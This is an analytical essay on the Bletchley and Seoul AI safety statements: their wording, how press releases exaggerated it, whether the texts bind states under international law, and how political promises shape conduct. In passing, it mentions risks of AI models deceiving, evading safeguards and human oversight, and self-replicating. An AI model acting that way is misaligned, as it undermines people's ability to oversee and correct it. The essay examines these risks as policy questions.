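The clearest deadline in either text is in W3, the third paragraph of the Statement's closing part. The ministers plan to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They plan this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France.

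W3 does well on most of the five questions. The states are to produce something fairly specific within a time limit, though they are to do so with others. An outsider could look for published proposals when the Paris summit opened, although governments might have circulated some privately.

The wording is still much softer than it looks at first. Suppose the ministers had written "We will agree thresholds before the Paris summit". Compared with that sentence, the real one gives way in several places:

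- "Plan" replaces "will", and a government can change its plans without breaking its word.
- The deadline applies to an "ambition", so a government that missed it would only have fallen short of a hope.
- The ambition is to develop proposals, so the ministers could meet it in full without agreeing a single threshold.
- The proposals are "for consideration", but the ministers did not say who would draft them or who would consider them.

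The deadline is also tied to an event rather than a calendar date, so it moves if the host reschedules. When the UK announced the French summit in November 2023, it expected the summit to take place in about a year, but it was held in February 2025.

W3 is therefore a real undertaking to work on thresholds, but a much weaker one to produce anything. It is still the best clause in the Statement for judging whether the ministers followed through, because with most of the others it would be hard to tell if nobody had acted.

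### The two texts side by side

The last column of this table is inference. No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on any of these clauses.

| Matter | What China accepted at Bletchley | What the Seoul ministers added | Harder for Beijing? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | Each country builds its own risk-based policies | Governments recognise a role in setting frameworks for commercially or publicly available frontier models | Probably not, since the rules stay national |
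| Safety testing | Developers have a particularly strong responsibility; the agenda includes testing tools and public capability | Governments recognise an increasing role in promoting external evaluations | Perhaps, if "external" came to mean foreign |
| Risk thresholds | None; countries could classify risks according to national circumstances | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before Paris | Plausibly, because others would help decide when a Chinese model was dangerous |
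| Weapons | Concern about misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Severe risk if a model helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons | Probably not, since the ministers added no legal obligations |
| Loss of control | Concern about "unintended issues of control" | Deception, evading safeguards and self-replication as examples of severe risk | Probably not |
| Scientific cooperation | Support for an inclusive research network | A plan to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines through safety institutes | Plausibly, because China would be exchanging test material with rivals |

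On this reading, the most likely obstacles are the thresholds in W3 and the sharing in paragraph 1.6. Both turn work that Bletchley left largely to each country into a partly joint project. The Bletchley Declaration let countries classify risks "based on national circumstances", a phrase that does not appear in the Seoul Statement. The nearest equivalent acknowledges "our different domestic capacities", which sounds more like an allowance for countries with fewer resources than for countries that disagree.

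The case is weaker than the table may make it look. A government could endorse paragraph 1.6 and share nothing, or endorse W3 and wait for others to make proposals. The phrase "other relevant institutions" would have let China choose which body took part. Little in these clauses would have stopped China from joining the list if it had wanted to. It may have been more concerned about where the work would lead than about what the clauses required, but that is hard to tell from the text.

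The language of values is a less convincing explanation. In the UK government's copy of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders call for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values", which Beijing might understandably object to, but the ministers' text does not include that phrase. The ministers did mention human rights and fundamental freedoms, but China had already accepted mentions of both at Bletchley.

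Parts of the Seoul Statement should have appealed to China. At Bletchley, its delegation had asked for developing countries to have more say in global AI governance. In Seoul, the ministers encouraged developing countries to take part in joint efforts and discussions, and committed to AI education that would help narrow the divides between countries. This is vaguer than what China had asked for, but it seems an unlikely reason for China to have stayed out.

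### When "recognise" becomes "commit"

Most people learn what a summit agreed from a press release or a news story, and both tend to use stronger verbs than the agreed text. The clearest example is the UK government's release at the end of the Seoul summit, which said that countries had recognised the danger of models evading human oversight "and committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards". In paragraph 1.4, which the release was summarising, the ministers acknowledged the necessity of preventing misuse and misalignment, "including by working with" developers, but did not commit to doing so.

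The same release used "committed" again to describe the ministers' support for small firms and researchers, this time accurately, because the ministers had used the word themselves. Readers would have to check the Statement to tell the accurate use from the inaccurate one.

Some of these uses of "commit" are worse errors than others. The release opened with "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks", where the ministers had written "plan". This exaggerates, but the Toronto coders would probably accept it as a loose description, since they count "intend to" as a commitment. Changing "acknowledge" to "commit" is worse because it adds an undertaking that the ministers' text did not contain.

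The UK had done much the same after Bletchley. In its release, it said countries had agreed to the urgent need to "collectively manage potential risks through a new joint global effort". Managing risks collectively goes well beyond the "respective" policies in the Declaration. A week later, ministers told the UK Parliament that the Declaration had "committed countries" to further scientific collaboration, which is closer to the text, since the countries had resolved to cooperate. They also said that participating countries had "committed" to develop state-led evaluation, although the word in the chair's statement is "plan". The UK government was more careful in its formal summary as chair, where it described the Declaration as "recognising a shared consensus" and did not claim that it committed anyone.

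Other writers also described the statements as commitments, including some with no summit to promote. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a summary above the full Declaration says that countries "commit to harnessing AI's benefits", although the word "commit" does not appear in the text below it. Yang (2024) wrote in China Daily, in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, that dozens of countries and companies had made "new commitments". The companies had signed something called commitments, but the countries' document was rather different.

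Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* calls W3's thresholds "red lines", which can mislead readers. A developer must not cross a red line, but under W3 it could pass a threshold and carry on, provided its safeguards brought the risk back down. The article also described the thresholds as points at which risks would be "unacceptable" without safeguards, where the ministers wrote "severe". In the UK's release, Donelan distinguished between companies, which were setting thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries, which would work out where risks become severe.

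Summaries also mislead by omission. Asia Economy's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*, a South Korean report on the same Statement, listed energy-efficient chips, intellectual property and the fair sharing of benefits among the Statement's contents. It did not mention thresholds, so its readers would not have known that the ministers had set themselves a deadline.

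## Testing whether a statement is legally binding

Whether a statement is legally binding depends on whether the states intended to create rights and obligations under international law. The Seoul ministers could have written "we commit" in every paragraph and still have made only political commitments, which states mean to keep but which create no legal obligation. The states almost certainly did not intend either AI text to be legally binding. But this conclusion needs an argument, because international courts have found binding agreements in some unlikely documents, including the minutes of a meeting.

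### What makes a text a treaty

Lawyers start from Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines a treaty as an agreement between states that is in writing and governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". China is a party to the Convention. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law.

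Both AI texts are in writing, and both are between states. (The European Union is not a state, but its name on the lists would not stop a text from being a treaty among the others.) The difficult part of the definition is whether international law governs the text, which depends on what the states intended. Governments sometimes describe their intentions differently once they are in a dispute, so courts look for outward evidence, roughly in this order:

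1. **The terms.** "Shall", "undertake" and "Parties" suggest a treaty, while "will", "intend" and "participants" suggest something less. The UK Foreign Office's guidance tells British officials to choose their words on this basis.
2. **The circumstances.** These include who negotiated the text, what they said they were producing, and what they had been discussing beforehand.
3. **The final clauses.** Treaties usually end with provisions on how states consent, when the treaty enters into force, and how a party can leave.
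4. **Registration.** Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN. A government that registers a text presumably thinks it is a treaty, although failing to register one does not make it invalid.
5. **Later conduct.** A government might submit the text to its parliament for ratification, or accuse another state of breaching it.

Neither a document's title nor a signature on it settles whether it is legally binding. In 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe, but the text stated that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter. By contrast, in *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty. Kenya's foreign minister and Somalia's planning minister had signed it, and it contained a clause bringing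 it into force on signature.

According to the law firm Aceris Law, the UK and Rwanda's 2022 memorandum of understanding on asylum seekers was not binding in international law, but the agreement they signed in December 2023 was. After the UK cancelled the asylum scheme, Rwanda claimed it was owed at least £60 million. In May 2026 a majority of a three-judge panel found that Rwanda had agreed in diplomatic notes of November 2024 to forgo the payments, according to Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal*.

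### A communiqué and some minutes

*Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978) is the leading case on the kind of text that summits produce. Greece and Turkey disputed rights to the Aegean seabed. In May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and gave the press an unsigned joint communiqué saying they had "decided" that the ICJ should resolve the question. Greece later went to the Court alone and argued that Turkey had consented in the communiqué.

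The ICJ held that a joint communiqué could in principle be a binding agreement, depending on its actual terms and the circumstances. Before the Brussels meeting, Turkey had said that the two governments would first have to negotiate the terms on which they would go to court together. In that context, the Court did not think the prime ministers had given either state the right to sue alone, so it had no jurisdiction. It reached this conclusion even though the prime ministers had used the word "decided" about a specific dispute, which is at least as firm as "resolve", the strongest verb in the Bletchley Declaration.

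The Court reached the opposite result in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994). In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks about a territorial dispute. The minutes recorded that the Saudi king would go on mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could take the dispute to the ICJ. Bahrain's foreign minister later said that he had meant to sign only a record of a political understanding, and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to conclude such a treaty on his own.

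The ICJ found that the minutes created rights and obligations, whatever the Bahraini minister had privately intended, because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted. Qatar's six-month delay in registering them did not change this. The main difference from the Aegean case seems to be that the ministers had settled what would happen and when, whereas the prime ministers had left the next step to further talks.

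### One state's promises, and a century of goodwill

A state can also bind itself without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers repeatedly said in public that the atmospheric tests planned for that summer would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974) the ICJ held that these statements bound France because they were public and specific, they came from people with authority to speak for the state, and other governments were entitled to rely on them. No other state had to accept the promise or offer anything in return.

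The ICJ has kept this rule narrow, which reduces the risk that a minister's speech at a summit will bind their state. It said in the same case that it would read restrictively any statement limiting a state's freedom of action. In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), it declined to hold Mali to a remark its president had made to a journalist, partly because Mali and Burkina Faso could have concluded an agreement if they had wanted to be bound. Delegations at a summit can do the same. Wu Zhaohui's offer at Bletchley to talk about AI regulation was also far vaguer than a promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

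Repeating a vague statement does not make it binding either, as Bolivia found in *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018). Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879. Over the following century, Chile said many times that it was willing to negotiate about giving Bolivia sovereign access to the Pacific. It did so in diplomatic notes, speeches and a declaration that both presidents signed in 1975. Bolivia argued that these statements had created a legal duty to negotiate. The ICJ rejected this argument by twelve votes to three. Expressing willingness to negotiate is different from accepting an obligation to do so, and the Court found the language of the presidents' declaration political despite the signatures.

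Bolivia also argued that the statements together created an obligation. The Court replied that they could not, since none of them had created one individually. A state therefore does not become legally bound merely by endorsing many summit declarations.

### When China argued that a declaration was binding

The South China Sea arbitration is the case closest to the AI summits because it concerned a multilateral declaration that China had signed. China was the party that wanted the declaration to be binding.

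The Philippines began the case in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one party take another to compulsory arbitration over many kinds of maritime dispute. China refused to take part, but in December 2014 it published a position paper arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The tribunal treated the paper as a formal objection.

Part of China's objection rested on the Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea, which China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in November 2002. In paragraph 4, they "undertake" to resolve their disputes peacefully, through consultations and negotiations between the states directly concerned. Under Article 281 of the Law of the Sea Convention, an agreement to settle a dispute by other means can keep it out of compulsory arbitration if the agreement also excludes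 any further procedure. China argued that paragraph 4 and a series of joint statements it had made with the Philippines since 1995 together formed such an agreement.

China's argument relied heavily on the verb "undertake". It pointed out that states often use the word in treaties to accept obligations, and it cited a 2007 judgment in which the ICJ had read it that way in the Genocide Convention. The argument was also supported by the form of the 2002 Declaration, a formal document with a preamble, signed by ministers, that called their states "Parties" throughout.

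The tribunal unanimously rejected the argument in its award on jurisdiction of 29 October 2015. As the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, summarised it, the Declaration was a political agreement that the states had not intended to be legally binding. The tribunal applied much the same test as the ICJ:

- **Terms.** Much of the Declaration reaffirmed duties that the states already had, and the duty to settle disputes peacefully was one of them. "Undertake" therefore did less work in paragraph 4 than it would have done in a clause creating a new duty. The passages on cooperation mostly described things that the states "may" do.
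- **Circumstances.** This was probably the most damaging evidence for China. In August 2000, during the negotiations, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had said that the code then under discussion would be a political document, and not a legal one for solving specific disputes.
- **Later conduct.** The tribunal thought that this confirmed its view. China and the ASEAN states were still trying to negotiate a code of conduct more than a decade later.

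China's argument would have failed even if the Declaration had been a treaty. The tribunal held that Article 281 would have barred arbitration only if the states had clearly excluded it, and nothing in the Declaration did so.

The next day, China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2015) declared the award null and void, with no binding effect on China. An arbitral award binds only the parties to the case anyway, so nobody could cite this one as a ruling on AI declarations. The award is useful for its reasoning, which follows ICJ cases that China had no part in.

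A critic of Beijing would struggle to use China's own argument to show that it regards declarations like Bletchley as binding, because that argument relied on the word "undertake", which the Bletchley countries did not use. The spokesperson's statement in 2000 is better evidence of how Chinese officials think about such texts. The officials distinguished between political and legal documents and said in advance which kind they wanted.

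### The International Law Commission's work in 2026

The International Law Commission, 34 experts elected by the UN General Assembly to help codify international law, is trying to clarify the test. It took up "non-legally binding international agreements" in 2023, and the French lawyer Mathias Forteau drafts the proposals as special rapporteur. A UN funding crisis shortened the 2025 session, so the Commission did not properly debate his second report until 2026.

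Santalova, who assisted the Commission's Russian member, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the Commission has provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. The members confirmed that whether a statement is legally binding depends on the participants' intention. The participants may state that intention expressly. If they do not, it can be established from other elements, "assessed as a whole".

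The members disagreed about how much weight to give an express statement that an agreement is or is not binding. In *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2025) had proposed that such a statement should be sufficient if all the parties made it. Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, explained in his statement *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* why the members changed this to "normally sufficient" and limited it to statements that an agreement is not binding. States might disclaim legal force in one clause and contradict themselves in another, for instance by sending disputes to a court. Some members wanted a presumption that a text with a disclaimer is not binding, but others objected to any presumption.

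Several details of the debate bear on the AI summits:

- The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no disclaimer. Fife recorded the view that nobody should infer from this that a text is binding.
- The Commission's definition covers agreements by "organs of the government". Opening the Seoul Statement with "We, the Ministers of" therefore does not take it out of the category.
- The drafting committee changed "any intention" to "an intention", in order to stress that it must be common to the participants. If one government privately believed that it was accepting legal obligations, that would not be enough.
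- Fife noted that states which join later may not share the intention of those that negotiated the text. There is no sign, though, that New Zealand understood the Bletchley Declaration differently when it joined.

A text can also contain both binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova reports that a Commission member, Louis Savadogo, cited the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, on piracy, whose drafters declared it non-binding except for one provision. Forteau had written that a binding provision automatically makes the whole text a treaty, but he agreed to deal with such exceptions in the commentary. This is a reason to read a declaration in full before classifying it.

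The Commission adopted its annual report on 30 July 2026 and issued the final version in September. *Report of the International Law Commission*, an agenda page of the General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee, lists the report for the Assembly's 2026 session. The draft conclusions are not binding, and the part that would help most, the list of relevant elements, is still missing because Forteau is not due to propose it until 2027. The members also discussed the ICJ's 2025 judgment in *Gabon/Equatorial Guinea*, but some warned against reading too much into it because the case mainly concerned whether a document was a treaty or only a draft of one.

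### The verdict on Bletchley and Seoul

Both AI texts look less like treaties than the 2002 Declaration did, and the tribunal held even that one to be political.

| | Qatar–Bahrain minutes (1990) | South China Sea Declaration (2002) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of consent | Foreign ministers signed | Ministers and a Chinese envoy signed | List of countries | List of ministers' countries |
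| Firmest language | Agreed steps with a date | "Undertake" | "Resolve" | "Are committed", "resolve", "plan" |
| Way to a court | Yes, the ICJ | None | None | None |
| Legal status | Binding (ICJ, 1994) | Political (tribunal, 2015) | Political, though no court has ruled | Political, though no court has ruled |

The wording of both AI texts clearly suggests that they are not legally binding. Neither uses the word "shall" or calls the states "Parties". Neither has clauses on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, and no government appears to have registered either one as a treaty. The Bletchley Declaration also has no procedure for joining, so the UK government added a note when New Zealand joined.

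The last line of the Bletchley page comes closest to treaty drafting. It defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their competences, probably only to cover the European Union.

The best evidence that the statements are binding is how the hosts described them. In its Chair's Summary, the UK government called the Bletchley Declaration "a landmark agreement". The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* reported that nations had "signed up" to developing proposals, in "a set of agreements". This wording may suggest that the UK government thought the texts were binding, but "agreement" is ambiguous, and the International Law Commission itself uses it for texts that do not bind. "Signed up" is a press officer's phrase and is unlikely to have been meant as a view on treaty law.

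Governments have used different language when they wanted to make law on AI. In September 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, under which "each Party shall" adopt measures to carry it out. The convention also has clauses on ratification and entry into force. China later chose a treaty as the basis for the AI organisation founded in Shanghai.

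The Bletchley Declaration therefore places no legal obligation on China. China would have no obligations under the Seoul Statement even if it were a treaty, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it.

China does have legal obligations on one subject in the Seoul Statement, chemical and biological weapons. In paragraph 1.3 the ministers mentioned Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors, and the two treaties that ban them. China is a party to both treaties, and the resolution binds every UN member. Xinmin Ma, the Commission's Chinese member, pointed out in its debate that states can refer to existing obligations in a non-binding text without creating new ones.

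### Could a state sue over the missing thresholds?

Suppose the Paris summit had opened with no proposals for the risk thresholds in paragraph W3 of the Seoul Statement, and Mexico wanted to bring a claim against Japan. Both countries had endorsed the Statement, and both accept the ICJ's jurisdiction, with some exceptions.

Mexico would fail at the first step, because Japan had no legal obligation to break. Even if it had, Mexico would have trouble proving a breach. The ministers planned to collaborate, and a state that attended meetings and exchanged drafts would have collaborated even if nothing came of it. The ICJ's predecessor similarly said in a 1931 opinion about Lithuania and Poland that a duty to negotiate does not include a duty to reach agreement. Mexico would also struggle to explain why the failure was Japan's in particular, because every endorsing government, including Mexico's,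 had shared the plan.

A claim against China would be weaker still. China did not endorse W3, and it has not accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

The answer would change if the ministers had signed something like this:

> Each Party shall submit a written proposal for thresholds of severe risk by 31 January 2025. This Agreement enters into force on signature. Any Party may refer a dispute about its interpretation or application to the International Court of Justice.

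"Each Party shall" replaces a shared plan with a duty on every state, so Mexico could identify which state had broken it. The date and the written proposal make a breach easy to prove. The clause on entry into force is strong evidence that the states meant the text to be legally binding, as a similar clause was in *Somalia v. Kenya*. The last sentence gives the Court jurisdiction. Without it, Japan would still have broken a legal obligation, but Mexico might have had no court to hear its claim.

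If the ministers had only replaced "plan" with "shall" in W3, lawyers could have argued either that it was binding or that it was not, though the Statement as a whole would still have looked political. Under the Commission's draft conclusions, adding a sentence saying that the text was not legally binding would normally have settled the question.

Even with the stronger version, Mexico could have won only a declaration that Japan was in breach and an order for Japan to submit a proposal. The Court could not have made anyone adopt the threshold.

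### Who can bind China, and what Washington records

China's domestic law gives a little more evidence about whether the Bletchley Declaration is binding. Under the 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, the State Council (China's cabinet) concludes treaties with other countries, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The premier and the foreign minister can sign for China without full powers, a document authorising someone to sign. Most other officials need one, although a minister can sign an agreement in the name of his own ministry without it.

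The Bletchley list names "China", not Wu's ministry, and Wu was only a vice minister. To conclude a treaty, he would normally have needed full powers, a document authorizing him to represent the state. There is no public sign that he had them, but governments rarely publish such documents, so this is only supporting evidence that the declaration is not binding. A state also cannot usually escape a treaty by pointing to its own procedures, as Bahrain's case shows. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, it would have to show a manifest violation of a fundamentally important rule of its internal law.

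The United States keeps a more useful record. Since September 2023, the amended Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to publish significant non-binding instruments and send their texts to Congress, as it already did with binding agreements. An instrument qualifies if it is likely to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if a leader of one of the congressional foreign affairs committees asks for it. Both AI texts date from after the change. If the State Department listed either of them as non-binding, that would be good evidence that the United States did not intend it to be binding. If it listed neither, officials may have thought the texts too minor to report.

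### Good faith and estoppel

Some lawyers think a non-binding text may have some legal effect. Santalova quotes Forteau's view that international law may still apply to such agreements in some respects. Other members of the Commission were more cautious about good faith and estoppel, the two doctrines a disappointed state would be most likely to invoke.

Good faith alone does not legally bind a state to a declaration it has endorsed. In *Border and Transborder Armed Actions* (1988), the ICJ said that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". It is hard to dispute that, as a matter of decent conduct, a state should not endorse a declaration and then act as if it never had. But the legal principle of good faith governs how states perform the obligations they have, so a claimant would first have to find an obligation in the declaration's text.

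Estoppel is more promising. It prevents a state from going back on something it has represented to another state, if the other state has relied on it to its detriment. A tribunal has applied it to political promises. In 1965 the UK separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, then its colony, and promised Mauritian ministers that it would return the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. It repeated the promise for decades after Mauritius became independent. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal held that Mauritius had relied on these assurances and that the UK could no longer deny that they were binding.

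Bolivia tried the same argument against Chile and failed. The ICJ said that Chile's expressions of willingness did not imply an obligation to negotiate, and that Bolivia had not shown it changed its position because of them. A state relying on the AI texts would have both problems. "We resolve to support" a research network is closer to Chile's expressions of willingness than to the UK's promise to hand back particular islands, and it is hard to name a government that gave something up because China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

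Non-binding texts also have some indirect legal effects. States can use them as evidence of how they understand a treaty, so a lawyer might cite paragraph 1.3 of the Seoul Statement to show that helping terrorists through an AI model falls within the concerns of the Biological Weapons Convention. But far more states belong to that convention than endorsed the Statement, and in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ gave little weight to resolutions that some parties to the whaling convention, including Japan, had not supported. Declarations can also contribute to customary law over time, though states that carefully avoid legal language give little sign that they think they are stating the law.

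Estoppel might matter more in the work that follows a summit. Suppose one country's AI safety institute gave its confidential tests for dangerous biological knowledge to another country's institute, after that country's government had promised in writing that no developer would see them. If a developer then trained a model on the tests, they would be worthless, and the first institute would have suffered a loss by relying on a specific promise. It might have a claim based on that promise, but not on the Seoul ministers' plan to share datasets "as appropriate".

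## Judging what a non-binding statement changes

A government that ignored the Bletchley Declaration would face no claim in court, so endorsing it can change what a state does only through politics. This effect is easy to overstate, because a state that endorses a text and then acts on it may have been planning to act anyway. The effect of endorsing is the difference between what the state did and what it would have done otherwise. Only the first is observable, so any judgement about a declaration's effect involves some guesswork.

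### Why governments make promises they can legally ignore

Treaties make a promise more credible by staking a country's reputation on it. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argued that governments often prefer informal agreements because they want to stake less. An informal agreement avoids a formal and visible pledge, needs no ratification, takes less time, and is easier to change or renounce. Informal agreements can still cover momentous subjects, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

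Summit declarations fit this account only partly, because governments announce them to the world's press. A state that endorses one therefore probably risks more of its reputation than it would in a quiet deal between officials, but less than it would with a treaty.

"Non-binding" also covers a wide range of arrangements. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as legally binding obligations that are precise and delegate authority to a third party, such as a court. Softer arrangements are weaker in legal obligation, precision or delegation, and the Bletchley Declaration is weak in all three.

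Negotiators also choose how much change to ask of states and how to review their progress, and they can trade either against how binding the agreement is. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but its negotiators wrote that developed countries "should" cut emissions, not that they "shall". According to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023), the United States probably could not have joined otherwise, because President Obama lacked the votes in Congress. The treaty does legally require countries to report on their progress. A non-binding target that states regularly report on may well change their behaviour more than a binding target that nobody checks.

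### How a political promise can affect conduct

Once a state has endorsed a text, other governments can quote it back to that state. In a 1982 communiqué, the United States pledged to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, and China has cited the pledge in its protests ever since. The sales continued, so being able to cite a promise doesn't ensure that it is kept. The best evidence that a promise has some influence on a government is how that government replies when accused of breaking it. American officials usually answer that the pledge depended on China's peaceful intentions towards Taiwan. They thereby accept that the communiqué matters but dispute what it means. Calling it irrelevant would suggest that it had no influence on them.

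Endorsement can also help officials win arguments at home. Someone who wants money for a model-testing laboratory can point out that the country has already endorsed a declaration calling for public capability of that kind. Evidence of this would include budget requests, ministry plans or notes to legislators that cite the declaration, especially if the same ministry had previously asked for money and received none. Most such documents are internal, particularly in China, so failing to find them proves little. The argument has limits. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that her agency prefers non-binding agreements because it can drop the work if its funding is cut.

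A declaration also gives later negotiators wording they can reuse. They are usually short of time, and copying a phrase that everyone has accepted is easier than reopening it. Evidence of this would be distinctive wording that wasn't in circulation before the declaration and reappears in later texts, ideally those of states that had once resisted it. But governments can use the same words without agreeing. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a Basic Principles Agreement on how the superpowers would conduct their relations. Lipson notes that it wrongly suggested the United States had accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence, and that the political scientist Alexander George called it "a pseudoagreement".

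Setting a date for the next meeting gives officials a reason to finish work, since few ministers want to arrive with nothing to report. If the date has this effect, drafts and announcements should cluster shortly before the meeting, and comparable work with no deadline should move more slowly. Clustering alone is weak evidence, because governments also hold back announcements they would have made anyway, so the date may have changed only the timing.

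Finally, a promise makes a reversal visible. A government that drops a policy has only changed its mind, but if it had promised the policy to others, any journalist can compare the promise with the new position. Signs that this matters include a government explaining itself at length, hiding what it is doing, or formally renouncing the text before acting against it. A determined government may still accept the damage to its reputation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and President Trump publicly abandoned it in 2018. In later talks Iran demanded guarantees against another American withdrawal, which suggests that the first had damaged the United States' reputation.

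### An illustrative calculation

Most of these effects depend on somebody noticing whether the state keeps its promise. This is because, in a simple model, a state keeps a promise if the cost of doing so, beyond what it would have spent anyway, is less than the chance that a breach is detected multiplied by the resulting loss of reputation.

Suppose a state has promised to test its most capable models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. All the numbers below are invented.

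| | No reporting date | Public reports due on a fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of keeping the promise | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that others detect a breach | 20% | 70% |
| Reputational loss if they do | 30 | 30 |
| Expected loss from breaking it | 6 | 21 |
| What the state does | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |

The reporting date makes a breach easier to detect, because everyone can see that day if the report is missing. It doesn't change the cost of testing or the size of the loss. With these numbers, the state keeps its promise once the chance of detection exceeds one in three.

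But the state could also skip the tests and publish a vague report saying that all is well. Suppose writing the report costs 1, and outsiders recognize it as hollow a quarter of the time. The total expected cost is then 8.5, which is less than the cost of testing. A deadline alone mostly produces reports without real testing behind them. To prevent this, outsiders would have to detect hollow reports more than 30% of the time, which probably means agreeing in advance what a report must contain.

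The reputational loss is the least certain number. Missing the date is much less embarrassing if half the other states miss it too. If that cut the loss to 10, the expected loss would be 7 and the state would break its promise even with the reporting date. As Lipson points out, a state already known for breaking its word has little reputation left to lose. A state may also care about its reputation with some partners and hardly at all with others, which a single number can't represent.

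### The objection that states only promise what they would do anyway

If keeping a promise adds no burden, a state will keep it whatever the chance of detection. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that this explains much of the apparent success of international agreements. They were responding to scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states mostly comply with treaties even without it.

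Downs and colleagues give the analogy of a school official who supports cutting music budgets and goes to concerts to count the wrong notes. She hears few and decides that rehearsals were a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. In the same way, governments choose which agreements to make and tend to avoid those they expect to break. Little can therefore be concluded from a high rate of compliance without knowing how difficult the promises were. Downs and colleagues call this difficulty the depth of cooperation and suggest measuring it by how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

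In one model of two countries that each gain by cheating on a tariff agreement, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion, though it consists of cases rather than a statistical test. The second US–Soviet strategic arms agreement, SALT II, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol that required them. Trade rules did become much more demanding, but governments strengthened the penalties at the same time.

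One reply comes from Chayes and Chayes, who held that most breaches come from unclear terms, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that governments should treat them as problems to solve together. This is plausible for the AI texts, since many of the endorsing states have few people who could test a frontier model. It is less plausible as a general rule. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20% bigger than it had announced, which is hard to attribute to confusion.

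The two sides also disagree about detection. Chayes and Chayes thought that a high probability of discovery would deter a deliberate violation even without sanctions. Downs and colleagues replied that transparency matters almost entirely because of the reaction it provokes. In the calculation above, for example, a 70% chance of detection produces an expected loss of zero if the state loses nothing when it is detected.

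Another reply is that some agreements were both deep and weakly enforced. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms made large cuts, with the strategic arms treaty reducing warheads by 40%. They suspect that these cuts owed more to the collapse of the Soviet system than to the treaties. That explanation is weakest for the missile treaty, because Reagan and Gorbachev signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, though Soviet policy was already changing quickly. The missile treaty also required intrusive inspections, so it doesn't show that a promise alone would have been enough.

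Shallow agreements can also deepen. In 1990 governments turned the Montreal Protocol's partial cuts into a complete phase-out. US antitrust officials told Bradley and colleagues that they use non-binding memoranda with countries they have less developed relationships with, such as China, India and Russia, and might move to a binding agreement once there is trust. One official called the memoranda "trust-building exercises". These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a modest first text, but successes are easier to remember, and most modest texts presumably stay modest.

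On balance, the objection applies strongly to the Bletchley Declaration, because so many of its clauses let states carry on with what they were already doing. Even if every endorsing country had a national policy on AI risk, that would be almost no evidence that the Declaration had worked. The clauses worth checking are those that could be followed only by giving something up.

### What the studies measure

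Bradley and colleagues did the largest study of how one government uses non-binding agreements. They collected more than 800 joint statements issued by the White House and the State Department, and more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 US agencies. Many of the formal agreements were unpublished, so the researchers made 23 freedom of information requests and sued three departments. Their collection is still incomplete. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 possibly relevant documents and had handed over only several hundred.

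Even so, by 2016 the non-binding agreements in their data were starting to outnumber the binding ones. In 57% of the formal agreements the agencies committed to regulatory cooperation, in 53% to exchanging information, and in 27% to future meetings or consultations. (Many did more than one.)

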